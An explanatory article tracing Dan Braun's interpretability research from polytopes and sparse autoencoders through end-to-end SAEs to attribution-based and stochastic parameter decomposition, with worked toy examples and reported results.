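# Dan Braun's work on end-to-end sparse dictionary learning and parameter decomposition

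## 2022 to 2023: Braun's early work and the problem of finding a network's parts

Dan Braun is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Most of his papers deal with how to divide a network into parts that a person can understand more or less separately. In 2022 he co-wrote an early report on sparse autoencoders, small add-on networks that break up the numbers a network computes. Sparse autoencoders became a standard tool of the field, but Braun and his colleagues saw faults in them. Largely for that reason, they have worked since 2025 on parameter decomposition, which breaks up the network's weights instead. Nearly all of these papers are joint work, so their claims belong to the teams and not to Braun alone.

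In 2022 Braun worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company, where he co-wrote a paper in September and a research report in December. He then joined the founding team of Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception. Apollo Research (2023) announced its launch on 29 May 2023 and listed Braun as lead engineer among its starting members. By August it named him and Lucius Bushnaq as the leads of its interpretability work. He later moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company, probably around the middle of 2025, since he posted a paper on stochastic parameter decomposition on 27 June of that year and Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* presents the method among the company's own research. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), dated April 2026 and posted as a preprint in October, lists Goodfire as his affiliation.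 In November 2026 The Information reported, in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, that OpenAI had looked into buying Goodfire. The same month OpenAI, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named Goodfire and Apollo Research among four outside organisations that will assess its models on site.

### Why single neurons make poor units

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse engineer a network by recovering the algorithm that training produced. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that this requires breaking the network into simpler parts and studying them in relative isolation, and it isn't obvious what the parts are. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, and this makes it hard to treat neurons as the parts, even though they look like the natural candidates. Black, Sharkey and colleagues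 (2022) showed examples in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, the September paper from Conjecture. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to dog noses and metal poles. Another, in the language model GPT2-Medium, responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

A toy example, simplified from one in that paper, shows how this can happen. A layer has two neurons, A and B. A picture of a cat sets A to 1 and B to 0, a picture of a dog sets A to 0 and B to 1, and a picture of a car sets both to 1. These values are the layer's activations, and they change from picture to picture. The next layer has a car detector, which adds A and B, subtracts 1.5, and outputs zero if the result is negative. This cut-off is called a ReLU and is very common in neural networks. A car gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the detector fires. A cat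 or a dog alone gives −0.5, so the detector outputs zero. The 1.5 and the multipliers on A and B, both equal to 1 here, are parameters, or weights, which were fixed by training and are the same for every picture.

A feature is a direction in activation space that represents something. The layer has three features, (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for dogs and (1, 1) for cars, but its space has two dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and it explains why neuron A looks polysemantic. A picture with both a cat and a dog also gives (1, 1), so the car detector wrongly fires. Superposition therefore works only if cats and dogs seldom appear together, or more generally if few features are active at once.

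Ablation means removing or shrinking a part to see whether the output changes. Setting A to zero on the car picture stops the detector from firing, so A mattered there, but doing the same on the dog picture doesn't change the output. Researchers can ablate weights in the same way.

Black and colleagues doubted that directions were a complete answer either. If a feature is a direction, making the activation vector longer should only make the feature stronger. But when they scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, the classifier's output changed to cheetah, because neurons in later layers switch on or off as values cross their thresholds. They proposed studying polytopes instead, which are regions of activation space where no neuron switches and the network acts as a single linear map.

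The evidence for this was decent but incomplete. Braun and his coauthors had predicted that clusters of nearby activations would have one meaning, and most did. Region boundaries were also denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it was absent in an untrained network. They also expected dense boundaries to mark the point where a scaled activation vector changes its meaning, but this held only when they scaled activations down. They weren't sure whether the gains justified the extra complexity. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the approach gave no way to describe a network through features that can be understood separately. In his next project, Braun went back to studying directions in activation space.

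### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network has more features than dimensions, the usual methods of dimensionality reduction can't find them all, since they return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, posted as an interim report on 13 December, tried a very simple alternative. It relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few features are active on any given input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector x from the network and processes it as follows:

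1. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W, adds a bias b and sets negative results to zero: c = ReLU(Wx + b). The vector c usually has more entries than x, and each entry gives the strength of one dictionary element.
2. The decoder holds the dictionary, a matrix D whose columns are directions of length one. It adds these up in the amounts given by c, which yields the reconstruction x̂ = Dc.
3. Training adjusts W, b and D to make the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁ as small as possible.

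The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is a coefficient α, chosen by the researcher, times the sum of the entries of c. In the two-neuron layer, an autoencoder with all three directions in its dictionary can write the car's activations (1, 1) as one unit of cat plus one unit of dog, with a penalty of 2α, or as 1.41 units of car, with a penalty of 1.41α. Both reconstructions are perfect, so using the single car feature gives a lower loss.

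Sharkey pointed out in a later review of the post that the penalty has the side effect of making the strengths too small. A reader gave a simple example in the comments. If an autoencoder with one feature reconstructs the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus the size of its guess, the best guess is 1.5 instead of 2.

Researchers judge the result with a few measures that appear in all the later papers. L0 is the average number of dictionary elements active on an input. To test whether a reconstruction preserves the information the network uses, they replace x with x̂, run the rest of the network, and measure how much worse it predicts text. Cross-entropy (CE) loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the CE loss on that token increases by ln 2, or about 0.69. KL divergence compares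 the model's whole next-token distribution before the swap, p, with the distribution after it, q. It is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It therefore detects changes that CE loss misses, such as when the correct token keeps its probability but the probabilities of other tokens change.

Researchers must also choose the size of the dictionary. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described size as a "knob" for resolution, where a small dictionary gives a coarse view of the model and a large one gives a finer view. A larger dictionary tends to divide one feature into several narrower ones, which is known as feature splitting. For example, a single punctuation feature might split into separate features for commas in lists and full stops after titles. This makes it hard to say how many features a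 network has, or which dictionary size shows the real ones.

### The interim report and its update

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge wanted to know whether the directions an autoencoder finds are the true ones or merely convenient for reconstruction. Nobody can check this in a real network, so they made artificial activations. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and built each data point by adding about five of them together with random strengths. Some features appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together. They scored the autoencoder by finding the dictionary element closest in angle to each true feature and averaging the cosine similarities, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery.

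The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely, which somewhat surprised the authors. It did so for penalty coefficients from roughly 0.03 to 0.3, and with dictionaries up to eight times as large as the true set. Larger dictionaries needed larger penalties, perhaps partly because the team had divided the penalty by the dictionary's size, a choice Sharkey later called silly. With too small a penalty, the autoencoder reconstructed the data well but still got the features wrong. This result matters a good deal for the later work because it shows that low reconstruction error is poor evidence of having found the right features, even in data where right features exist.

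The true features of a real model are unknown, so the researchers needed signs of a correct dictionary that didn't depend on knowing them. The toy data suggested some. Dictionary elements that never activate began to appear once the dictionary was too large or the penalty too high. Both parts of the loss stayed roughly flat across the range of good penalties. Correct dictionaries of different sizes also agreed with one another, which the researchers explained by reasoning that there is only one correct solution among many incorrect ones.

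None of these signs appeared clearly in a language model, a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters that the researchers had trained on Wikipedia text. Even their largest dictionaries for it had no dead elements, the loss showed no obvious peaks, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different features. Their possible explanations included autoencoders that were too small or undertrained, noise in the data, and the possibility that real models have no consistent features of the kind built into the toy data. They also gave a very tentative estimate of more than 100,000 features in a model with an internal width of 256, and worried that extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training them. Sharkey later regretted publishing the estimate, because many readers made too much of it, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders were undertrained.

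Results from April 2023 fit that suspicion. In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge cut the language model's width from 256 to 16 and made the toy data harder, with eight features per dimension instead of two. The plots for toy and real data then looked much more alike. They very tentatively estimated that the layer they studied had between 512 and 1,024 features, about 600 of them easy to label.

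Their slides include a random sample of 31 dictionary elements. Some have a clear meaning, such as the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", Greek letters, or the 9 in dates of the form 19xx. Six are labelled "polysemantic", four of those with a question mark, and a few others combine things like the word "parking" and the token "Im". The update lists a comparison with plain neurons or random directions as a next step, so it doesn't show that the autoencoder did better than either.

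The method still spread quickly. Two larger papers used it or a close variant in 2023, one that Sharkey supervised and one from Anthropic. Goodfire later listed the interim report first among its references on SAEs. Sharkey guessed that the post had brought this line of research forward by 0.1 to 4 months.

### What the loss leaves out

These autoencoders have a more basic weakness that better training does not remove. The loss compares activations with their reconstructions, without involving the rest of the network. Suppose the two-neuron layer had a third neuron that tracked the picture's brightness, with values in the hundreds, and that all of its outgoing weights were zero. The neuron would not affect any output, but training would still push the autoencoder to represent brightness, because errors in brightness would add far more to the loss than errors about cats and cars. Activations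 carry regularities from the input data, and a dictionary can describe these very well whether or not the network uses them. Sharkey argued similarly in the review that SAEs find directions that are separable in the activations, and that these are probably not the ones that matter most to the network's function.

Experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) support the worry. SAEs trained on transformers with random weights got quality scores broadly similar to those for trained transformers, across model sizes and layers. Because a random network has learned nothing, the usual scores are a poor guide to whether a dictionary reflects learned computation, though the result doesn't prove that features found in trained models are spurious. The true features of language models are also unknown, which is why *SynthSAEBench* (2026) still uses synthetic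 data with known features, as the interim report did. Braun and his colleagues first tried to repair the loss with end-to-end SAEs, which they posted in May 2024, and from January 2025 they turned to the weights themselves.

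## 2024: Looking for the features a network uses

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) proposed judging an SAE by the network's output instead of by how well the SAE copies the activations. They call a feature functionally important if it helps explain the network's behaviour on its training distribution, and they wanted a loss that rewards finding such features.

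Lee Sharkey came up with the idea and designed most of the experiments. Braun led the analysis and code development, Jordan Taylor led the interpretability scoring, and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill led the study of reconstruction errors. According to Apollo Research, the paper was a spotlight at an ICML workshop. It then appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The claims in the NeurIPS abstract are the same as those in the May 2024 text.

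### Two new losses

The new SAEs have nearly the same encoder and decoder as the standard ones, and only the training differs. Training replaces the activations x at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction x̂, a swap researchers already used to test SAEs. It then adjusts the SAE to bring the model's next-token distribution after the swap, ŷ, closer to the original distribution, y, while using few dictionary elements. The model's weights stay fixed.

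The end-to-end loss is therefore

KL(ŷ, y) + α‖c‖₁

where α‖c‖₁ is the same sparsity penalty as before. The reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² is gone. In the earlier example of a brightness neuron with no outgoing weights, an SAE trained this way has no reason to represent brightness, because getting it wrong doesn't change the output and representing it adds to the penalty.

This loss compares only the final outputs, so it can miss changes in how the model computes them. Suppose a later layer contains two numbers, P and Q, and the output depends only on P + Q. On some input, the original model has P = 3 and Q = 0, but with the SAE inserted it has P = 0 and Q = 3. The output is the same and the KL divergence is zero, but a researcher who studies the dictionary would learn about a computation that the model doesn't normally perform.

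Braun and his coauthors worried about exactly this, so they tried another loss that also compares the activations at later layers:

KL(ŷ, y) + α‖c‖₁ + β/(L − l) · Σₖ ‖âₖ − aₖ‖²

Here L is the number of layers, l is the layer with the SAE, and the sum runs over the layers k from l + 1 to L − 1. The original activations at layer k are aₖ, those with the SAE inserted are âₖ, and β sets the weight of the new term. In the example, swapping P and Q would add 3² + 3² = 18 to the sum. The sum excludes layer l, so the SAE can still leave out whatever later layers do not use. Braun and his coauthors acknowledged that the extra term may also encourage less important features. The "downstream SAE" below is trained with this longer loss.

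### Results on GPT2-small

The main experiments used GPT2-small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The SAEs read its residual stream, the running vector of 768 numbers to which each layer adds its results, just before layer 6 (counting from zero). Each dictionary started with 60 × 768 = 46,080 elements. Training used 400,000 samples of web text, each 1,024 tokens long. The authors then picked three SAEs that did similar damage to the model's predictions and compared how many features each one needed:

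| SAE | L0 | Elements still active after training | CE loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

GPT2-small has a CE loss of 3.139 on this text. An increase of 0.145 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about 13.5%. At that increase, the standard SAE used about 69 features per token, and the end-to-end SAE used about 27. The downstream SAE used about 37 and increased the loss slightly less. It also had the fewest dictionary elements that still activated, at 15,000.

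At any given L0 between 50 and 300, both new kinds of SAE increased CE loss less than 45% as much as the standard SAE did. Layers 2 and 10 gave similar results, as did a much smaller model trained on children's stories.

The new SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as standard ones. At layer 6, a standard SAE took 4 hours 45 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, and the new ones took about 11 hours 20 minutes. The standard SAE would probably not catch up with the same computing time, since Braun and colleagues found no noticeable gain from giving it a dictionary two thirds larger or twice as much text. They had also put more effort into tuning the standard SAE than the new ones, so the comparison may understate the new ones' advantage.

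In layer 10, for example, the standard SAE used part of its dictionary to reproduce a value that the model hardly used, much as in the brightness example. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks the directions in a layer by how much the activations vary along them. The top-ranked direction at this layer mostly marks the first token of a text, where the activations are unusually large. The standard SAE had a cluster of 593 features that pointed away from this direction, while the downstream SAE had only two such features. The researchers then replaced the value along this direction, for every token after the first, with a value from another text. The output barely changed, with a KL divergence of 0.01, less than for any other of the top 30 directions.

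The downstream SAE also had less feature splitting. The standard SAE had separate features for "by" in phrases like "led by", "stop by" and "Directed by", while the downstream SAE had features that covered "by" or "from" in many contexts. The downstream SAE's dictionary directions were also somewhat less tightly clustered. But it made finer distinctions in at least one region, which mostly responds to the marker between documents. It had 48 features there, compared with two for the standard SAE.

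An SAE that needs fewer features could still be harder to understand. To test this, the team had GPT-4 Turbo explain about 200 features per SAE, each from five texts that activated it strongly, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo use each explanation to predict the feature's activations on other texts. At similar L0, the standard and downstream SAEs scored about the same. At similar CE loss increase, the downstream SAEs scored higher at layers 2 and 6, with no significant difference at layer 10. The team called the score an imperfect measure, but it gives no sign that the new method makes features less interpretable.

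### Different seeds and different routes

When the team retrained the purely end-to-end SAE with another random seed, it performed about as well but learned quite different features, which was a serious weakness. Standard and downstream SAEs each learned similar features from one seed to the next. The purely end-to-end SAE also had much larger reconstruction errors at every later layer, so the model was probably reaching similar outputs by a different route, as in the example with P and Q. The downstream SAE largely avoided this, and its errors in the later layers were almost the same as the standard SAE's.

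A reader checked the seed result in the comments on the paper's LessWrong post, wondering whether the features might still activate on the same tokens even if the dictionary directions differed. They didn't, and the tokens that activated matching features overlapped much less for end-to-end SAEs than for the others.

This is a problem for finding the network's own parts. If many different dictionaries give the same output, a low KL divergence can't show which of them the network uses, or whether it uses any. Agreement between seeds isn't enough either, because standard SAEs also agree across seeds while representing things the network doesn't use.

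Braun and his co-authors also discussed an objection based on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Researchers had been using the CE loss increase to judge SAEs, and the new method trains on something very close to it. Braun's team replied that an explanation of a network should explain as much of its performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This is a good reason to care about performance, but it doesn't show that the measure stays reliable under optimisation. The purely end-to-end SAE suggests it doesn't, since it scored very well while finding unstable features. Including the later layers' activations in the loss helps, although they are only a proxy for the computation.

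### Later work on the method

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, showed that most of end-to-end training's improvement in CE loss can be achieved with much less compute. Full end-to-end training needs extra passes through the model at every step. It also prevents researchers from shuffling activations from different texts, or storing activations once and reusing them for several SAEs. Karvonen instead trained SAEs in the standard way and added the KL divergence to the loss only for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens.

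On Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, this method matched or beat full end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels and took about half the time. It did worse at the sparsest level, with 20 active features per token. The short fine-tune generally removed 20 to 50% of the CE loss increase. A rank-two adjustment to the SAE's weights, a very small change, achieved more than half of that gain. Karvonen concluded that standard SAEs contain a simple error that several methods can correct. If so, part of the gap Braun's team measured may come from this error rather than from the standard SAE having learned the wrong features.

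Karvonen also ran SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, and fully end-to-end SAEs scored notably lower than the others on several tests despite having similar CE losses. One of these tests checks whether a researcher can change a single fact about a city, such as its location, without disturbing another, such as the language spoken there. Karvonen suggested that the lack of shuffling might explain the lower scores, or that the features might be truer to the model but harder to detect with current tests. Nobody has established which explanation is correct. Karvonen's training loss also included the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer, which both of the 2024 losses leave out, so this was not an exact test of either.

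The problem with random seeds also affects SAEs that aren't trained end-to-end. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), Liu found that SAEs reach a low reconstruction error long before their features agree across seeds. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the error levelled off by epoch 20, while agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Longer training might help end-to-end SAEs too, but Liu's result doesn't show this.

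Other researchers still use the output comparison as a test. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) extends the approach by measuring the KL divergence with sparse features in place, then ablating the most active features to see how much more the output changes.

### Weights that can change without changing behaviour

In the same month as the end-to-end paper, Braun coauthored two papers led by Lucius Bushnaq that approached the problem through the network's weights and gradients. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) set out the theory. Braun's contribution was running experiments with two colleagues on early versions of the method it proposes.

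The loss landscape is the loss seen as a function of all the network's weights, like height over a map. It is degenerate where someone can change the weights without changing the loss. The authors wanted to count only changes that leave the network's behaviour the same, so they replaced the training loss with a "behavioural loss", the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and those of the original. They described three situations that create this freedom:

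- **Redundant activations.** Suppose neurons A and B always have equal values on the training data, and a later neuron computes 2A + B. Weights of 3 and 0 would give the same result, and so would 10 and −7. Someone who reads the last pair might conclude that B suppresses the later neuron, which would be an accident of how the network happens to store the sum.
- **Directions that later layers ignore.** The brightness neuron has no effect on the output, so its incoming weights can take any values.
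- **Neurons that switch on and off together.** If two ReLU neurons are active on exactly the same inputs, the network can mix their values in certain ways and undo the mixing in the next layer. Even a single neuron allows a simple version of this, since doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights changes nothing.

In the first case the equivalence holds only on the training data, so the three networks would behave differently on a new input where A and B differ. The paper argues that training usually penalises large weights, which would push the pair towards 1.5 and 1.5, a solution that ignores any difference between A and B.

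To measure how many weights really matter, they borrowed from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models with this kind of redundancy. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of weight space where the behavioural loss is below a small threshold ε. The effective parameter count is

N_eff(ε) = 2ε · d log V(ε)/dε

For example, take a network with three weights and a loss of w₁². Only w₁ affects the loss, and it has to stay between −√ε and √ε to keep the loss below ε, so the volume grows in proportion to √ε. The formula then gives 2 × ½ = 1 effective parameter, which matches the one weight that affects the loss. The threshold ε lets researchers ignore small differences as noise, although Bushnaq and colleagues left open how to choose it.

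This matters for finding a network's parts because the weights contain structure that has nothing to do with the computation. The team argued that a description of the network should stay the same under all such harmless changes. For two of the sources, redundant activations and synchronised neurons, they proved that one can harmlessly change the weights to remove interactions between directions in neighbouring layers, which should make the network easier to divide up.

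They also gave a heuristic argument that training favours networks made of separate modules. Singular learning theory predicts a bias towards more degenerate solutions. If two modules don't interact, a change inside one that doesn't raise the loss still won't raise it when the other module changes, so the number of ways to change the network without raising the loss is the sum across modules. If the modules do interact, two changes that are harmless separately can raise the loss together. For example, with a loss of w₁²w₂², either weight can move away from zero alone, but not both at once. They cautioned that the argument holds only with everything else equal, and that networks might have many more non-modular solutions than modular ones.

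### The local interaction basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, turned part of this theory into a method and tested it. Braun led the development of the code and, with Goldowsky-Dill, scaled it up to language models. The method describes each layer with a new set of directions, in other words a change of basis:

1. Run PCA on the layer's activations. Drop directions along which they hardly vary, and rescale the rest so that they all vary equally.
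2. Working backwards from the output, compute how strongly each remaining direction affects each feature in the next layer, over many inputs. These effects form a matrix of gradients called the Jacobian.
3. Rotate the directions to line up with the Jacobian's singular vectors, which are the independent directions of influence on the next layer. Drop those with almost no influence, and scale the others by how much they have.

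PCA alone would keep the brightness neuron because its values vary a lot, but the third step removes it. The rotation should also leave each feature connected to as few features in the next layer as possible, though the authors hadn't proved that it always does. Unlike an SAE, the method can't return more features than the layer has dimensions, so it assumes there is no superposition.

On small models, the new basis improved on plain PCA in some ways but not all. The team trained five transformers to add two numbers modulo 113. Across the five middle layers, the new basis included three features that were irrelevant to the output, compared with about 14 for PCA, but its features were no more likely to have a single clear meaning. In small image classifiers, the new basis needed fewer connections between layers than PCA in every case. It also represented the distinction between animals and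 vehicles with a single direction at each layer, where PCA spread it over several. When the researchers set this direction to the average value for the correct category, the classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they had understood what the direction does.

On GPT2-small the method mostly failed. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but PCA found much the same thing, and a random sample of the other directions was hard to interpret. The team could remove 80 to 95% of the connections while keeping the increase in cross-entropy loss below 0.1, but they could also do this with PCA, and the new basis was only slightly better. It was consistently better in the attention and MLP layers of a much smaller language model. Bushnaq and colleagues judged that even a similar gain on GPT2-small would not have helped researchers understand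 the model much better.

They suspected that the assumption of no superposition was wrong for language models, and they found SAE features easier to understand. They still hoped to extend the underlying theory to networks with more features than dimensions. The work on degeneracy directly inspired the first parameter decomposition method, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* in January 2025. That method looks for directions in weight space that the network needs on some inputs but not on others.

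## January to June 2025: Decomposing weights in toy models

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* presented a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Braun, Bushnaq and Stefan Heimersheim were the core contributors. Sharkey, who also worked on the paper, told Daniel Filan in a June 2025 podcast interview, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, that it combined his thinking about the faults of SAEs with Bushnaq's search for a theoretical basis for taking networks apart. The team tested APD only on toy models, small networks whose parts they knew, or thought they knew, in advance.

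### The case for weights

The APD team counted feature splitting and reconstruction errors among the problems with SAEs. Another problem is that networks seem to spread some computations over several attention heads or layers, and it isn't clear how to adapt SAEs to either case.

SAEs also don't explain how features are arranged. In one SAE, the feature for Einstein pointed in a similar direction to features for physics, German things and famous people. An SAE treats these as separate features, so it can't explain why their directions are similar. Braun's team suspected that the network applies the same physics-related computations to everything that points in the physics direction, and that finding these computations would explain the arrangement. They didn't test this idea in the paper.

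A more general problem is that activations are the results of computations, not the computations themselves. Goodfire compared studying activations to trying to understand a program from its runtime variables without reading the source code.

All of a network's weights, listed in order, form a vector in parameter space. A parameter component is another vector of the same length, so it can include weights from any neuron, head or layer. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may be scattered over many neurons and layers, but together they form one direction in parameter space. When the network uses the fact, changing its weights along this direction changes the output. On other inputs, removing this component should not change the output. This resembles the degeneracy that the same researchers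 studied in 2024, but considered one input at a time.

### Three requirements

There are endless ways to write one vector as a sum of others. The team wanted a decomposition with three properties:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the network's actual weights.
- **Minimality:** as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's behaviour on any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little computational machinery as possible.

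Some of these requirements are easy to satisfy without learning anything. The whole network, taken as a single component, is faithful and uses only one component per input, but it isn't simple. A neuron-by-neuron description is also faithful, but it is needlessly long and its parts are polysemantic. The team based the requirements on the minimum description length principle, which holds that the shortest description of some data is the best one. Here the description covers what the network does on each input, and its length grows with the number of components used and the complexity of each.

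Filan asked whether such a method finds parts that really exist in the network or only the neatest way to describe it. Sharkey was undecided. He said that even for a hand-designed network, the designer's account may just be the shortest of several equivalent descriptions.

The team also used these ideas to define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Under this definition, "cat or car" would be a feature only if the network had a mechanism specifically for that combined category.

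### How APD works

APD starts with a set of random components and adjusts them over many batches of data. Each round of training involves four steps:

1. Add up all the components and penalise the mean squared difference between the sum and the network's weights.
2. Run the network on an input and compute gradients, which give how fast each output changes as each weight changes. Combine these with a component's own values to get its attribution, an estimate of how much the output depends on that component.
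3. Add up only the k components with the largest attributions, and run the network again with this sum as its weights. Penalise any difference from the original output. In some experiments the team also compared hidden activations, for much the same reason as in the downstream SAE.
4. Penalise the rank of the components that were active.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can write to. A rank-one matrix is about as simple as a matrix can be, because it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Rank takes only whole values, so it is hard to reduce gradually. APD therefore raises each of a matrix's singular values, the strengths of its independent directions, to a power p between 0 and 1, and penalises the sum. With p = 0.5, one direction of strength 1 gives a penalty of 1, while two directions of strength 0.5 give a penalty of 2 × √0.5 ≈ 1.41, so training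 favours fewer directions.

This measure of simplicity depends on how the network is divided into layers. If one network performs a computation in a single layer and another performs essentially the same computation across several, APD may count the second as more complex. The team considered this a flaw because they wanted to find the algorithm's structure, not the architecture's.

### Five features in two dimensions

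The first test used a toy model of superposition that researchers at Anthropic had published in 2022. It takes five inputs, most of them usually zero, squeezes them into two dimensions and tries to recover them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has two rows and five columns, and the columns point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose each column has length 1 and only the first input is active, with a value of 1. Then Wx is the first column, and WᵀWx contains its inner products with all five columns, which are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying the ReLU gives 0.69 for the first output and 0 for the rest. Setting the other four columns of W to zero changes the inner products to 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, but the final output is the same.

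Each column therefore matters only when its own input is active. This suggests splitting W into five rank-one matrices that add up to W, each of which keeps one column and has zeros elsewhere. The network needs only one of them per active input. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, can't produce these five because W has rank two, which limits it to two parts.

APD found them, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 between the true columns and the closest learned ones, but the learned columns were too short, at 0.893 of the true length. In a larger version with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the learned columns were 0.935 of the true length. The team suspected that the rank penalty caused the shrinkage because it conflicted with the need to match the output. The five-feature model was also very brittle to train, and APD succeeded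 on it only after the team changed how they computed the attributions, which didn't help elsewhere.

### A hundred functions with fifty neurons

For a harder test, the team trained a network to compute more functions than it had neurons. The network had 50 neurons and 100 inputs, most of them zero at any time, and its target output for each input x was x + ReLU(x). A naive solution would use one neuron for each of 50 functions and leave the other 50 uncomputed. The trained network had a lower error than this and spread each function over several neurons.

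APD learned a separate component for each of the 100 functions. To test this, the team removed half of the components at random. The output barely changed when they kept the components responsible for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply when they removed those too. There were exceptions, because some components also helped compute a second function.

The team then split the 50 neurons between two layers. APD again found components for individual functions, and these now spanned both layers, as the team had hoped working in parameter space would allow. But the results were less clean, and more components handled two functions.

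The network probably wasn't doing what they had built it to do. Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025) later traced its advantage to an unintended feature of the setup. Heimersheim supervised their work, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, which appeared on LessWrong on 23 June.

The network adds its inputs to the output of its neurons. Before doing so, it maps the 100 inputs to random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space and then reads them back. The random directions overlap slightly, so each input comes back mixed with a little of the others. The neurons have to compensate for this, and their real task is to produce

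yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where M describes the mixing. This extra job looks like a nuisance, but the network's whole advantage depends on it. The naive solution has an error of 0.083 per feature, and the trained network reaches about 0.06. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing, training no longer beat 0.083. When they increased it gradually from zero, the error at first fell almost in a straight line. Braun's team had supposed that the mixing only helped the network to train. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing and then continued its training without it, and the error immediately rose to the naive level or above.

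This is strong evidence about where the advantage comes from, although they couldn't fully explain how the network exploits the mixing. It means that success on this network is poor evidence that APD can separate functions computed in superposition, though it doesn't show that APD's components were wrong. Braun's team had suspected a difference of this kind and called the phenomenon "compressed computation" to avoid confusion. In 2026, a version of the network without mixing, trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, did share its neurons among all 100 functions, so a suitable test now exists.

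### From APD to SPD

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) presented SPD, a successor to APD that they had mostly developed at Apollo Research. SPD addresses three problems that made APD impractical.

APD uses too much memory because every component is as large as the whole network. SPD instead splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, each the product of a column and a row. In the network with 50 neurons, the matrix leading into the neurons has 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 weights, but a rank-one subcomponent of it takes only 50 + 1,000 = 1,050 numbers. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, so superposition isn't an obstacle. However, SPD splits a mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several layers into pieces that someone has to group afterwards.

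APD is also very sensitive to k, the number of components allowed to be active. Researchers have to choose k in advance, but they wouldn't normally know the right value for a real network. If k is too high, for example, APD spreads one function over several components. SPD has no k and instead learns how many subcomponents each input needs. Researchers only set how strongly to penalise using them, and SPD is much less sensitive to that choice.

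The third problem is that gradient attributions are unreliable. Suppose an output is 1 − ReLU(1 − w), where the weight w is 3. The output is 1, and small changes to w don't affect it, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero. But removing w would change the output to 0. SPD avoids this problem by removing subcomponents by random amounts during training.

To decide how much it may remove, SPD learns a causal importance g for every subcomponent on every input. A very small neural network predicts g from how strongly the current activations point in the direction that the subcomponent reads. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay intact. If g is 0, it should be possible to remove any part of it without changing the output. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask:

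m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, so m always lies between g and 1. If g is 0.6, for example, SPD may remove up to 40% of the subcomponent. Training penalises any change in the output under these masks, and it also penalises the g values themselves. The second penalty pushes every g towards zero, and the first pushes it back up wherever a removal does damage. SPD keeps APD's faithfulness loss but drops the rank penalty, since its pieces already have rank one.

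### Why the masks are random

APD tests whether components are unneeded by removing all the supposedly unneeded ones at once, running only the top k, and checking that the output stays the same. In their later paper on language models, Bushnaq and colleagues explained that this test is too weak because two components can cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing even though removing only one changes the output.

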